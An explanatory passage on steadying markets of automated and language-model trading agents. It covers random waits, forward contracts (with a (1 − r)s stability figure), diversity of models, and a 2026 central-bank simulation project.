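Random timing prevents a rush that occurs only because agents act at the same time, much as staggered decisions steadied the cobweb market. A developer can easily add a random wait, although an agent that waits may lose a bargain to one that does not. A platform can avoid this unfairness by making every agent wait a random time. But Huberman and Hogg's agents already review their choices at random moments, and they still oscillate if their information is too old.

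Forward contracts fix in advance who will use a resource and at what price. If contracts cover a fraction r of the agents, divided between the resources in the equilibrium proportions, only the others can react to a report, and the population's slope falls to

(1 − r)s.

With s = 3.4 and reports one review interval old, contracts covering about a third of the agents would be enough to stop the swings. Covering 71 per cent would make the market stable at any delay. These figures are calculated from the two-resource model, but Scherrer and colleagues' proof about registered network paths relies on a similar commitment. However, contracts keep agents on the same resource even when their needs change. They should also expire at different times, because if a thousand ended on the same day, all those agents could switch at once.

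Diversity of models is harder to achieve. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* found less variety in strategy among language models than among people, and in Saxena and colleagues' experiment a market of six different models still formed bubbles. A firm that spreads its work over several models must also use some that are worse or more expensive. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can neither control nor see which models its trading partners use unless an agreement requires disclosure. Even with disclosure, a regulator would need to test how the models react together.

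Such tests have begun. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, launched *Project Logos* with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to observe language-model agents managing portfolios in a simulated market. The project will compare them with rule-based agents, look for causes of correlated behaviour and test interventions. The same design could also be used to test the effects of delay, by varying how old the prices are when the same agents receive them.

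Reid and colleagues note that no central authority can set rules for every agent in markets on the open internet. A regulator can order an exchange to halt trading, but it cannot easily pause thousands of independent buyers and sellers in different countries. Contracts and random waits do not require such an authority, and a seller can also limit how quickly it accepts new customers or raise its price as each one arrives.
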